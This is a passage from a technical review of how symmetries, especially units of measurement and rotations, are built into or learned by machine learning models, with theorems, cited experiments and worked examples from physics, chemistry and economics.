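We can also impose a symmetry on a model after training it. To predict the output for one input, we apply every transformation in the group to that input, run the model on each version, and average the results. (If the output should change too, we first transform each result back.) Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved that this can't increase the expected squared error, under three conditions:

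- The true function respects the symmetry.
- The distribution of inputs is invariant, so a transformed input is as likely as the original.
- The group is *compact*. Roughly, this means that its transformations don't go on for ever. Rotations are compact because a full turn brings us back to the start.

Compactness guarantees that we can give every transformation equal weight in the average. For an invariant target $f^*$, the proof is short. Let $\bar f$ be the average of the predictor *f*, and let $f^\perp = f - \bar f$ be the part that averaging removes. Then $f^\perp$ averages to zero over each orbit. The remaining error, $\bar f - f^*$, is constant on each orbit because both functions are invariant. The product of the two therefore also averages to zero over each orbit, and since the input distribution is invariant, its expected value is zero. When we square $f - f^* = (\bar f - f^*) +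 f^\perp$, the cross term vanishes and leaves

$$E\big[(f - f^*)^2\big] = E\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + E\big[(f^\perp)^2\big].$$

So averaging reduces the error by exactly the size of the part it removes.

Without the condition on the inputs, averaging can increase the error. Suppose the true output is always 1, the symmetry is the reflection from *x* to −*x*, and the predictor returns *x*. Averaging the predictor over the reflection gives 0 for every input. If the inputs are 1 and −1 equally often, the original predictor has squared errors of 0 and 4, or 2 on average, and averaging lowers this to 1. But if every input is 1, averaging raises the error from 0 to 1.

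Elesedy and Zaidi also calculated the exact gain for linear regression with *p* independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance. When *n* is greater than *p* + 1, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 a}{n - p - 1},$$

where *a* is the number of independent linear functions that averaging reduces to zero. With 20 inputs and 121 examples, ordinary regression has an expected squared error of 0.20$\sigma^2$ beyond the noise. If the answer doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, *a* is 19 and the error falls to 0.01$\sigma^2$. If the only symmetry is that we can flip the sign of one input, *a* is 1 and the error falls only to 0.19$\sigma^2$. For linear regression, then, what matters is how many unknown coefficients the symmetry removes, and the gain shrinks roughly as 1/*n*.

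Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026) tried averaging on published neural networks in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*. One network predicts how a fluid full of self-propelled rods will move. Averaging over the eight rotations and reflections of a square reduced its error after one time step from 0.063 to 0.035 without retraining. Averaging didn't help a network for shear flow, because the starting conditions in that dataset broke the symmetry of the equations.

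### Why changes of units don't fit

Changes of units fail two of the three conditions. We can keep making the unit of mass ten times larger without limit, so the rescaling group isn't compact. We also can't choose a change of units uniformly at random, because every range from one power of ten to the next would need the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

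The same argument rules out an invariant distribution of data. Masses between 1 and 10 kilograms would have to be as common as masses between 10 and 100 kilograms, and so on for ever in both directions, whereas real datasets cover a limited range.

We could average over a limited range of unit changes, say up to a factor of ten each way. But the result would depend on where that range was centred, so it would not be exactly independent of units. The average would also include poor predictions, because a model trained on masses of around a kilogram would have to make predictions for masses far outside its training range.

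### Averaging around a circle

Villar and colleagues recovered part of the theory with Weyl's unitarian trick, which multiplies each base unit by a complex number of absolute value 1 instead of a positive number. These complex numbers form a circle, which is compact, so we can average over them.

Consider a formula for a dimensionless output that contains two masses, such as

$$3 + 2\,\frac{m_1}{m_2} + 5\,m_1.$$

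Multiplying both masses by a complex number *z* doesn't change the first two terms, but it multiplies the third by *z*. Since *z* averages to zero around the circle, the average is $3 + 2m_1/m_2$. Averaging this way removes every term with the wrong units and leaves the rest unchanged. It only works for formulas that also make sense for complex numbers, such as sums of products of powers, which rules out many neural networks.

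If the inputs are complex numbers whose distribution is symmetric around the circle, Elesedy and Zaidi's argument works, so deleting these terms can't increase the expected error. Villar and colleagues point out that this doesn't carry over to real-valued measurements. For example, if *xy* is dimensionless and *x*/*y* isn't, the argument requires the product of these two terms to have an expected value of zero. But the product is $x^2$, whose expected value is positive unless *x* is always zero.

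Deleting terms with the wrong units after training can make a model's predictions worse. Suppose the true law is *xy*, but *y* was always close to 1 in the training data. The learner can't distinguish *xy* from *x*/*y* and may fit ½*xy* + ½*x*/*y*. If we then delete the *x*/*y* term because it has the wrong units, the predictions will be half as large as they should be.

Villar and colleagues avoid this by training on dimensionless inputs from the start, so there is nothing to delete. But the theorem doesn't directly apply to their approach, because it compares a model with its own average and we would need to compare two separately trained models.

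A units-equivariant model has an automatic advantage outside the training range when the inputs change but the dimensionless numbers do not, as the rescaled pendulums showed. Villar and colleagues conjecture that units equivariance also helps when the dimensionless numbers have a different distribution in the test than in training. Their double-pendulum test with wider parameter ranges supports this, but they left a proof for future work.

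### Letting the data set the weights

Two newer papers do not require equal weights. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (Beck and Ochs, 2025) averages over each orbit, weighting every point by how often it occurs in the data. In the reflection example where every input is 1, all the weight goes to *x* = 1. The averaged predictor then returns the correct value, 1, both at *x* = 1 and at *x* = −1, which never occurs in the data.

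Beck and Ochs prove that this kind of averaging can't increase the expected error, even if the group isn't compact and the data aren't invariant. The true function must still respect the symmetry. They also assume that every transformation except the identity moves every input, and that the measure of error is convex and doesn't change under the symmetry. Squared error in joules fails the last condition because it changes when we switch to ergs. To apply the theorem, we would have to predict a dimensionless output or measure errors relative to a natural scale.

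Zhou and colleagues look for the units-equivariant function closest to a trained model, as measured by the average squared difference on the data. Replacing the model with this function can't increase the expected squared error either, provided that the true law is units-equivariant and new data come from the same distribution. For a dimensionless output, their method gives the same result in theory as Beck and Ochs's average, because the constant closest to a set of values is their mean. In practice, we have to estimate the closest function from limited data, because we don't know the distribution exactly and two training examples rarely lie on the same orbit.

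Zhou and colleagues tested several methods on an artificial law for the force of a fluid on an object. They began with a regression on 260 terms, only 10 of which had the right units. The table shows the typical error as a fraction of the typical force:

| Method | Units used in training | Each base unit changed by up to a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original regression | 0.016 | about 10¹³ |
| Weyl's trick | 0.081 | 0.081 |
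| Converting each input to standard units first | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Closest units-equivariant function | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| New regression on the 10 correct terms | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Weyl's trick made the error in the original units five times as large, so the problem with real data also occurs in practice. The third method chooses units that make three of the variables equal to 1, as in the earlier argument about drag on a sphere. This rescaling is exact for the true law, but here it gave the trained regression inputs unlike any in its training data. Finding the closest units-equivariant function nearly halved the error, as we might hope from the theory. A new regression on the correct terms did best, but the test suited it well because the true law was a sum of just three such terms.

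The same paper tests more clearly why the data distribution matters, using the transformations of special relativity, which also form a non-compact group. When the input distribution was symmetric under the compact group used for averaging, Weyl's trick reduced the squared error from 1.37 to 0.18 with 300 training examples. When the distribution lacked that symmetry, the trick raised the error from 8.6 to 15.7 with 100 examples.

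Neither paper gives a learning rate that depends on the number of dimensions. Beck and Ochs instead bound the true error by the training error plus a term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This term also depends on how far training moves the model from its starting assumptions, and imposing the symmetry can only reduce that distance. In a test on recognising three-dimensional shapes of varying size, building in invariance to size cut the error rate from about 72% to 42%, and the bound from about 80% to 53%. These bounds can be very loose, and for one set of photographs the bound on the error rate was 133%.

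### Counting dimensions with logarithms

We can see why units should save data without averaging over unit changes. As in the proof of the Pi theorem, we take logarithms of the inputs and ignore the directions in which a change of units shifts them. With *m* inputs and *r* independent dimensions among them, *m* − *r* directions remain. Once we also divide out the units of the output, learning the law over any bounded range of measurements is an ordinary regression problem with *m* − *r* inputs. The formula at the start of this section then applies with *d* = *m* − *r*, whether or not the group is compact.

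So the example with *d* = 6 and *d* = 3 also describes a law with six inputs and three independent dimensions. For drag on a sphere, *d* falls from 4 to 1. With *s* = 4, reducing squared error a hundredfold takes about 180 times the data instead of 1,000 times.

Taking logarithms also gives a distance that doesn't depend on the choice of units. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) bounds the gap between training error and true error by counting how many small balls it takes to cover the space of inputs, and this bound requires a distance that the symmetry preserves. A change of units rescales the difference between two masses, but it doesn't change the difference between their logarithms.

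The constants we have ignored can offset some of the saving. If the density, speed, diameter and viscosity each vary by a factor of 10, the Reynolds number varies by a factor of 10,000. The learner has only one input left, but its range is four times as long on a logarithmic scale, and relatively few examples fall near the ends. The saving is also smaller if some of the original inputs hardly vary, because even an ordinary learner then has fewer than *m* dimensions to cover.

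A known symmetry may save little data if the law is simple. The logarithm of a pendulum's period is a linear function of the logarithms of its mass, length and the strength of gravity. Someone who guessed this form without knowing about units could find all four coefficients from four exact, well-chosen measurements. Knowing the units reduces this to one measurement, a much smaller saving than the learning rates for general functions suggest.

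The slower rate also assumes a learner that treats all six directions alike. The proof that no method can beat that rate applies to functions that vary in all six. If the law depends on only three combinations of the inputs, a more flexible method might discover this from the data and learn faster, even without information about units.

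## Do large models and large datasets make built-in symmetry unnecessary?

A flexible learner might also discover a symmetry for itself, and many researchers expect this to happen as models and datasets grow. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) connects this view with the "bitter lesson" of computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that methods with built-in human knowledge tend to lose in the long run to general methods with more computing power. If that holds for symmetry, building it in helps small models and may hinder large ones.

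The largest experiments on this question concern rotations rather than units. If we rotate a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. We can build this rule into a network, which makes it exactly equivariant, or train an *unconstrained* network, without the rule, on randomly rotated copies of the examples. With this *data augmentation*, the network learns the symmetry only approximately.

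### The case for learning rotations from data

The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 model for predicting the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. It relies on augmentation instead of the built-in rotational symmetry of AlphaFold 2. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 3's developers found no benefit from equivariant architectures. A very successful model can therefore do without built-in rotational symmetry, but AlphaFold 3 changed in other ways too, so we can't tell from its success what dropping the symmetry contributed.

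Models of atoms provide more detailed evidence. An *interatomic potential* predicts the energy of a collection of atoms and the forces on them, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) makes probably the strongest recent case for unconstrained models. It uses the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which began as an interatomic potential, to predict other properties of molecules.

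Part of their argument is about how much computation equivariant networks need. These networks describe an atom's surroundings with angular patterns of increasing detail. Order 0 is a plain number, order 1 is a vector, and higher orders capture finer variation with direction. In the simplest implementation, the computation needed to combine these patterns grows as the sixth power of the highest order, so going from order 2 to order 4 takes 64 times as much computation. Faster methods exist, but networks still rarely go above order 4.

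This cutoff can remove information the network needs. If an atom has six neighbours at the corners of a regular octahedron, the patterns of orders 1 to 3 cancel, and the neighbours' directions first show up at order 4. Abbott and colleagues tested this on slightly distorted gold crystals, fitting each model to one structure and testing it on 99 others. When the target's order was above the cutoff, the equivariant network MACE either couldn't fit it or often did no better on new structures than predicting zero. With a high enough cutoff, MACE worked well. PET has no cutoff, and all but its smallest version handled every order. The smallest version also did so after a small change to its output layers, and it ran 1.7 times as fast as a MACE model of the same size with a sufficient cutoff.

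The researchers also predicted how 7,184 molecules absorb and scatter light. Three sizes of PET had average scores between 0.994 and 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.996 for an equivariant model based on MACE. Larger versions of PET generally had smaller symmetry errors and smaller errors overall.

Learning symmetry instead of building it in doesn't seem to have caused most of the remaining failures. For one fluorine-containing molecule, the score ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on the molecule's orientation, yet averaging over all orientations didn't make the predicted spectrum more accurate. Among the badly predicted spectra that the researchers screened, averaging over 24 orientations helped appreciably for only one molecule. They think the failures occurred mainly because the training data contained few molecules of those types. The symmetry error tends to be large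 where the model has learned little, so it can even be a useful warning, which an exactly equivariant model doesn't provide.

### How an unconstrained model acquires a symmetry

In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied how PET learns about rotations. They rotated each input in many ways, rotated the predictions back, and measured how much the predictions varied. An exactly equivariant model would give no variation. After 2,000 passes through the training data, the error from this variation was typically 10% of the total error for energies and 31% for forces.

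The symmetry appeared quite suddenly. For about the first 20 passes, the predicted forces behaved mostly like plain numbers that don't rotate with the molecule. Then they switched to behaving mostly like vectors, and the errors fell gradually after that.

Other targets were much harder. One was a quantity that changes sign under reflection, calculated for 1,000 distorted copies of a small molecule. PET made no progress for about 120 passes and then learned it quickly. Another was the order-8 part of a molecule's electron density, which PET did not learn in 2,000 passes, ending up predicting zero everywhere. Its symmetry error fell as this happened, because rotation doesn't change zero, so a small symmetry error doesn't mean a model is accurate.

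Domina and colleagues solved the second problem by giving the network angular patterns up to order 4 or 8 as inputs. Patterns up to order 2 weren't enough. PET could therefore learn the symmetry from data only when its inputs already described the geometry in enough detail. Supplying such inputs still builds in knowledge, though in a milder form than exact equivariance.

### Colliding objects

To learn whether the advantage of built-in symmetry shrinks with scale, we need to train models with and without it at many sizes, rather than study finished models. Brehmer and colleagues did this with simulations of rigid objects falling and colliding. In each scene, the models had to predict the next positions of 3 to 10 objects from two earlier moments. They compared an ordinary transformer with one that had symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts in position built in. Both models had other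 knowledge built in, such as that the objects keep their shape.

They first varied the amount of training computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, with practically unlimited data. If *C* is the number of operations, the best achievable squared errors were about

$$\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}} \;\;\text{(ordinary)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}} \;\;\text{(equivariant)}.$$

The equivariant model's error was about half the ordinary transformer's throughout the range. Because errors fall so slowly with computation, these formulas imply that the ordinary transformer would need about 21 times as many operations to match it at the small end of the range and about 9 times as many at the large end. The two exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the advantage really shrinks across the range.

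The practical saving is also uncertain. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but actual training times differed by up to a factor of ten between models with the same count, partly because their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. This difference could cancel most of the advantage until someone writes faster code. The largest language models of 2024 also used about a million times more than 10¹⁹ operations.

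They then fixed the computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of different training examples. With few examples, each repeated thousands of times, the ordinary transformer did much worse than the equivariant one. Augmenting the data by randomly rotating and shifting the examples on each pass closed this gap, so augmentation can make up for a shortage of data. When the dataset was so large that the model used each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model still did better with the same computation.

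### Thirty-four million molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a larger effect in interatomic potentials. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecules, usually with a single pass through the data. For each type, the error fell as a power of the amount of data and as a power of the amount of computation. The table gives both exponents, along with how much more data or computation it would take to halve the error:

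| Network | How it handles rotations | Data exponent | Data to halve error | Computation exponent | Computation to halve error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | not built in | 0.31 | 9.4 times | 0.14 | 130 times |
| EGNN | built in, using vectors | 0.39 | 5.9 times | 0.17 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | built in, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 4.0 times | 0.26 | 15 times |
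| eSEN | built in, using higher-order angular patterns | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 0.40 | 5.6 times |

A larger exponent means the advantage grows with scale, the opposite of what we would expect from the bitter lesson. The networks ranked similarly when the researchers measured training time on identical hardware, so slow equivariant code didn't erase the advantage.

Augmentation didn't close the gap either. In one test, the networks trained on 1% of the data, repeated 100 times. The plain network eventually overfitted without augmentation. Random rotations let it improve at the same rate as on fresh data, but eSEN also kept its faster rate, so the gap kept growing. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry made each training step take about six times as much computation and left the computation exponent unchanged. Averaging the plain network's predictions over rotations lowered its errors by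 a constant factor but didn't change the exponent.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that researchers shouldn't leave it to models to discover symmetry, but I think their results show something slightly different.

 

EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, yet their data exponents range from 0.39 to 0.75, a much bigger difference than the one between EGNN and the plain network. Exact symmetry therefore can't explain most of the spread.

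The theory in the previous section also predicts a much smaller effect than the one observed. A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates, or 57 if we ignore its position and 54 if we also ignore its orientation. In the formula for the learning rate, going from 57 dimensions to 54 raises the exponent by less than 6%, whereas the exponent for eSEN is more than twice that of the plain network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make a similar point and call for a new theory.

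A more likely explanation is that the better networks describe geometry in more detail. GemNet-OC uses information about four atoms at a time, and eSEN uses higher-order patterns. When the researchers raised the highest order within eSEN from 2 to 4, the computation exponent rose. This comparison rules out many differences between architectures as the cause, but every version of eSEN has the symmetry built in, so it measures the value of detail rather than of symmetry.

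The plain network was also a fairly weak baseline, and it got worse when the researchers added layers. They left out ordinary transformers because training them was unstable, and they didn't test PET, which might have a better exponent. So the study is good evidence that the choice of architecture still matters with millions of examples, but weaker evidence that exact symmetry is the reason.

### When approximate symmetry isn't good enough

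A small symmetry error can matter in a long simulation even if it barely affects the average test error. By Noether's theorem, a system whose energy doesn't depend on its orientation conserves angular momentum. A learned energy that depends slightly on orientation can produce a small false torque at every step.

In *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models*, Klintebäck, Ortner and Silberman (2026) simulated three particles on a circle for 10 million time steps, starting with zero total angular momentum. When they added a small term that broke the symmetry, angular momentum quickly stopped being conserved. They argue that such errors generally grow exponentially, except in unusually regular systems.

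They also proved that, in a simple polynomial model, augmenting with *T* random rotations reduces the symmetry error roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rotations. A carefully chosen set can make the model exactly symmetric, but it has to be large enough for the polynomial's degree. In three dimensions, the sets they used contain 43 rotations for degree 4, 960 for degree 14 and 207,576 for degree 51. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but Abbott and colleagues found the same square-root rule when they averaged separately trained copies of PET. Averaging eight copies cut the symmetry error by a factor of about 2.8 and took roughly eight times the computation.

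Many tasks don't need this much precision. One example is finding a molecule's stable shape, the arrangement where the forces are zero. Klintebäck and colleagues show that, under natural conditions, small errors in the forces cause only small errors in that arrangement, whether or not the model respects the symmetry. Even in simulations, angular momentum matters more for some systems than for others.

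In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) measured the leftover errors in 64 published models. Their 14 tests check properties that any correct potential must have, so the tests don't require quantum calculations for comparison. On the rotation test, most models with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98 out of 1, while PET and two other unconstrained families, ORB and AllScAIP, scored about zero.

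A score of zero can reflect a small error, since a deviation of only 0.008 is enough for a score that rounds down to 0.000. Higher numerical precision also gives models an advantage in these tests, but this can't explain the gap, because several equivariant models at the lower precision scored above 0.99. The larger PET model did well on most of the other tests, including those for whether its forces are consistent with a single energy. That consistency conserves energy in a simulation, and a model can have it without rotational symmetry if it calculates forces as derivatives of a predicted energy.

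Building in one symmetry doesn't guarantee a related one. One version of eSEN scored 0.98 for rotations but only 0.04 on a test with mirror reflections. Hänseroth and Dreßler don't argue for excluding any type of model. They suggest that training unconstrained models on more rotated copies would be a remedy that takes little computation. This seems optimistic, since PET already trains on random rotations and the square-root rule means that further improvement takes a lot of computation.

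### Why units are a different case

The main argument against built-in rotational symmetry is that it makes networks slower and harder to design. This argument hardly applies to units. We can calculate dimensionless inputs with a few multiplications before the data reach the network, and use any architecture, including an ordinary transformer. The network doesn't have to combine angular patterns or use a cutoff.

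Data augmentation is harder for units than for rotations. A finite number of rotations can cover every orientation fairly evenly, but units can be rescaled by arbitrarily large or small factors. If each of three base units varies over a millionfold range, making one copy of an example for each combination of powers of ten takes 7³ = 343 copies, because each range contains seven powers of ten, counting both ends. A trillionfold range takes 13³ = 2,197 copies and still leaves out larger and smaller units. Domina and colleagues note that their measure of symmetry error has the same problem with non-compact groups.

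One recent result makes augmentation look more promising. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to recognise three-dimensional shapes, using copies enlarged or shrunk by various factors. The transformers still recognised the shapes at scales well outside the training range. Scale was one of the easiest symmetries to learn, mainly because transformers use *layer normalisation*, which divides a set of internal values by their spread, so any factor that multiplies all the values cancels.

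But a change of units usually multiplies different inputs by different factors. For the weight on a spring, switching from kilograms to grams multiplies the mass and the stiffness by 1,000 and leaves the length and gravity unchanged. Dividing all four numbers by their common spread doesn't undo this. In the same study, the transformers had the most trouble with transformations that can stretch different directions by different amounts. The study didn't test unit changes like this one, so a transformer might be able to learn them, but the success with a single scale factor doesn't show that it would.

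### Units in large pretrained models

Tabular foundation models are pretrained on many different tables of numbers, with no information about units, and make predictions for a new table from a few example rows. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) tests whether these models benefit when the Pi theorem reduces a physical law to fewer variables. If the models had found this reduction themselves, their errors should depend on the number of dimensionless numbers. Instead, the errors depended on the number of columns in the table, and for most models the number of dimensionless numbers explained little more of the error.

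TabPFN-3 was a partial exception. Its lead over the other models was largest when the inputs formed no dimensionless numbers. All 26 of those problems were simple products of powers, so the paper attributes the lead to their simple form rather than to any use of units. These models receive only numbers, so we couldn't expect them to know the units in advance. But the result suggests that broad training isn't enough for them to discover the reduction, so dimensionless inputs may still help.

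Other models train on simulations of many physical systems, such as fluids, sound waves and magnetised gases. Each dataset has its own variables and scales, so the designers have to put them into a common form. *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (2025) pretrains on 12 datasets, normalises each variable separately within each dataset, and supplies physical coefficients as additional information. This puts all the numbers in a similar range but, like ordinary standardising, doesn't make the model independent of units.

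For a fluid, we could instead divide lengths by the width *W* of the region, speeds by a typical speed *V*, and times by *W*/*V*. The only coefficient left in the basic equations for an incompressible fluid is then the Reynolds number, $VW/\nu$. Two flows with the same Reynolds number and the same starting pattern would give the model identical inputs, even if one were a thousand times larger.

*Scale-Consistent Learning for Partial Differential Equations* (2025) rescales problems to a region of standard size and gives the network a dimensionless number, such as the Reynolds number, as an input. It also criticizes existing foundation models for not explicitly capturing how physical systems at different scales are related.

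*Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) makes the opposite case. Its transformer, GPhyT, has no explicit physics-specific features and infers how a system behaves from the example states it receives. It outperformed another model trained on many kinds of physics and could handle boundary conditions and phenomena it had not been trained on, but was less accurate than conventional simulation over long periods. Inferring behaviour from recent states could reduce the need for units, since those states show how fast things are changing.

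However, larger models and more pretraining haven't reliably produced general physical knowledge. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compared models of the same size with and without pretraining, and pretrained models of different sizes. Pretraining helped with only some combinations of architecture and equation, and larger models were sometimes worse than smaller ones. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of units, so they can't show that dimensionless inputs would have fixed the problem. A direct test would pretrain the same large model on the same simulations with and without dimensionless inputs. There is still little evidence of that kind, and the small-scale tests described earlier suggest that any benefit would appear mainly outside the training range.

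The main obstacle to using dimensionless inputs in large models is probably organising the data rather than the amount of computation. Someone has to list the relevant variables and constants for every dataset, with their units, and the dimensionless numbers differ between systems such as a fluid and a magnetised gas. If a dataset leaves out a relevant constant, such as Planck's constant, the dimensionless inputs will be wrong or incomplete.

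Models that answer questions in words face a related problem. Suppose a video shows a sliding block, and the question gives the block's real length and asks for its speed. If the stated length doubles and the video stays the same, the correct speed doubles too. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) tested eight models on this kind of question and trained a small one to change its answers in proportion.

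In one comparison, the researchers trained the small model only on correct answers at the original scale. Its accuracy at that scale rose by 9.4 points, but a measure of how strongly its answers followed the stated scale fell from 0.66 to 0.18. A model whose answers change in exact proportion to the scale can also be wrong by the same factor at every scale. Imposing proportionality only at inference, without training for it, didn't improve accuracy.

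## What carries over to problems without physical units?

Units make an unusually convenient symmetry. We know exactly how each number changes when the units change, a correct law survives the change in every example, and a complete set of invariants is easy to compute. The difficult part is making sure that no relevant input is missing. Other kinds of data tend to fail more of these conditions:

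| Data and transformation | Transformation known exactly? | Answer preserved in every example? | Inputs complete? | Complete invariants easy to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements, new units | yes | yes | if no constant is missing | yes |
| Images, rotation | yes | no | often not | with some effort |
| Graphs, renumbered nodes | yes | yes | if only the graph matters | no |
| Household finances, new currency | yes | yes | rarely | yes |
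| Text, rewording | no | no | rarely | no |

### Images, graphs and text

Turning a 6 upside down gives a 9, so rotating an image can change the right answer. We can see this as a missing input, the direction the reader takes as up. Villar and colleagues stress that a change of coordinates is harmless only if we transform every relevant direction, and for a digit, up is one of them. If a model received that direction along with the image, rotating both would leave the right answer unchanged.

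In a similar experiment on a double pendulum, a rotationally symmetric network wasn't given the direction of gravity but could learn one unknown vector during training. This vector ended up within about 0.01 degrees of the true direction. The method works only if the direction is the same in every example, so it wouldn't work for pages scanned at random angles, which would each need their own vector.

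A *graph* is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The numbering of the nodes is as arbitrary as a choice of units, so the symmetry under renumbering is exact. However, the invariants are hard to compute. Twenty nodes can be numbered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and computing invariants that distinguish all graphs that differ in more than their numbering would solve the *graph isomorphism problem*, which is to decide whether two graphs differ only in their numbering. Villar and colleagues give this as the reason efficient and fully general graph networks are hard to build.

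Most graph networks use invariants that are easier to compute, based on each node's neighbours, but these can discard too much information. For example, every node has two neighbours both in a ring of six identical nodes and in two separate rings of three, so a basic network of this kind gives the same output for both graphs. Dimensionless numbers avoid this problem, because two lists of positive measurements that agree on all of them differ only by a change of units.

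Text has no comparable list of exact transformations. "Big" and "large" are often interchangeable, but "my big sister" doesn't mean "my large sister". Researchers can still train models on reworded copies of their examples, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues include language among the fields where data augmentation is the most common way to encourage an approximate symmetry. Text does have one exact symmetry, because the numbers assigned to words in a program's vocabulary are arbitrary. But language models use these numbers only to look up entries in a table, so they already respect this symmetry and would not benefit from having it built in.

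### What a debt ratio leaves out

Economic data come closest to physical measurements, because switching from dollars to cents can't change anyone's behaviour. Suppose a lender wants to use a household's yearly income *Y* to predict whether it will repay a debt *D*. The ratio *D*/*Y* doesn't depend on the currency, but it has the dimension of time, because debt is in dollars and income is in dollars per year. A household that owes $15,000 and earns $30,000 a year owes half a year's income. Multiplying by the interest rate *i*, say 6% per year, gives the dimensionless number *iD*/*Y* = 0.03, which means interest takes 3% of the household's income.

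A household that owes $150,000 and earns $300,000 has the same ratio. But if basic living costs are $25,000 a year for both, the poorer household has $5,000 a year left and needs at least three years to repay, while the richer one could repay in under seven months. The ratio wrongly discards the level of income because the list of variables omitted living costs *C*, not because the currency symmetry fails. With *C* included, there are four variables and two independent dimensions (money and time), so the Pi theorem gives two dimensionless numbers, *iD*/*Y* and *C*/*Y*. The second is 0.83 for the poorer household and 0.08 for the richer one.

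In economics, it is hard to avoid leaving out relevant quantities. Savings, tax thresholds and minimum wages are all amounts of money that could matter, and a lender has no established theory for determining when the list is complete.

It is also easy to assume more than the units justify. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog suggested that people's opinions on economic policy might depend, apart from where they live, on a single number,

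$$\frac{(I - E)(A - 18)}{H},$$

where *I* is yearly income, *E* is core expenses, *H* is the local price of a house, and *A* is age, with 18 as the voting age. For someone with an income of $50,000, expenses of $30,000 and a local house price of $300,000, it is 0.8 at age 30 and 2.8 at age 60. A 30-year-old who could save $70,000 a year would also score 2.8, and so should think like the 60-year-old. Units don't imply this. The five quantities, counting the voting age, leave three dimensionless numbers, and reducing them to one is a guess about people that would need testing.

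### How much a false symmetry costs

An invariant classifier must give the same answer for every input on an orbit. If the correct answers on the orbit differ, the best it can do is to give the most common one and get the others wrong. Let *P*(*O*) be the probability that an input lies on orbit *O*, and *P*(*O*, *y*) the probability that it lies there and its correct answer is *y*. Adding up the unavoidable mistakes gives

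$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \sum_{O}\Big[P(O) - \max_y P(O, y)\Big].$$

Neither more data nor a larger network can lower this minimum error rate. If all ten digits are equally common and every upside-down 6 could be a 9, the two digits make up 20% of the inputs. The classifier can get at most half of these right, so its error rate is at least 10%.

In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this bound and tested it on printed digits. A network that was invariant under the eight rotations and reflections of a square got 92.5% right, compared with 96.6% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 63% on 6s, 76% on 9s and at least 93% on every other digit. Its overall accuracy was slightly above the supposed limit of 90%, probably because in some fonts a 9 isn't exactly an upside-down 6. On handwritten digits,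 the symmetry also reduced accuracy on 2s from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a 2 flipped vertically looks like a 5.

If the output is a number, the best single prediction for an orbit is the average of the correct values, and the remaining squared error is their variance. For example, if the correct values are 1 and 3 equally often, an invariant model should predict 2, and its mean squared error is 1.

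A symmetry can hurt performance even when this floor is zero. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the table were different shades of grey, so the mirror image of a scene never appeared in the data to conflict with the symmetry. But a network with mirror symmetry could tell left from right only by learning which shade was on which side, while an ordinary network could use position directly. The symmetric network succeeded 71.5% of the time and the ordinary one 99.5%. The paper contrasts this result with *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), where symmetries of this kind improved performance.

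### When a false symmetry still pays

With little data, assuming an approximate symmetry can reduce error even though the symmetry is false. Suppose we measure the grip strength of someone's left and right hands *n* times each. The measurements have a standard deviation of 10 newtons, and the true strengths differ by 2 newtons. If we average each hand separately, the expected squared errors add up to 200/*n*. If we treat the hands as identical and use the overall average for both, the noise contributes only 100/*n*, but the false assumption adds a fixed error of 2. The two methods have equal error at *n* = 50, and the overall average is better only below that. With 10 measurements of each hand, the totals are 20 for separate averages and 12 for the overall average, while with 1,000 they are 0.2 and 2.1.

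Nembé (2026), in *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation*, proves that the same tradeoff holds exactly for estimates of a random curve's covariance (how its values at different points vary together) that are averaged over a finite symmetry group. The gain from averaging is the estimation error it removes minus the squared asymmetry of the true covariance. With more data, the estimation error shrinks but the asymmetry doesn't, so the true covariance must be closer to symmetric for averaging to help.

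*Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks* (Huang, Levie and Villar, 2023) derives a similar trade-off for linear regression. In one example with three inputs, the true function is exactly symmetric under swapping two of them but only roughly symmetric under reordering all three. Assuming the larger symmetry gave smaller errors with up to about 35 training examples, even though that symmetry was not exact.

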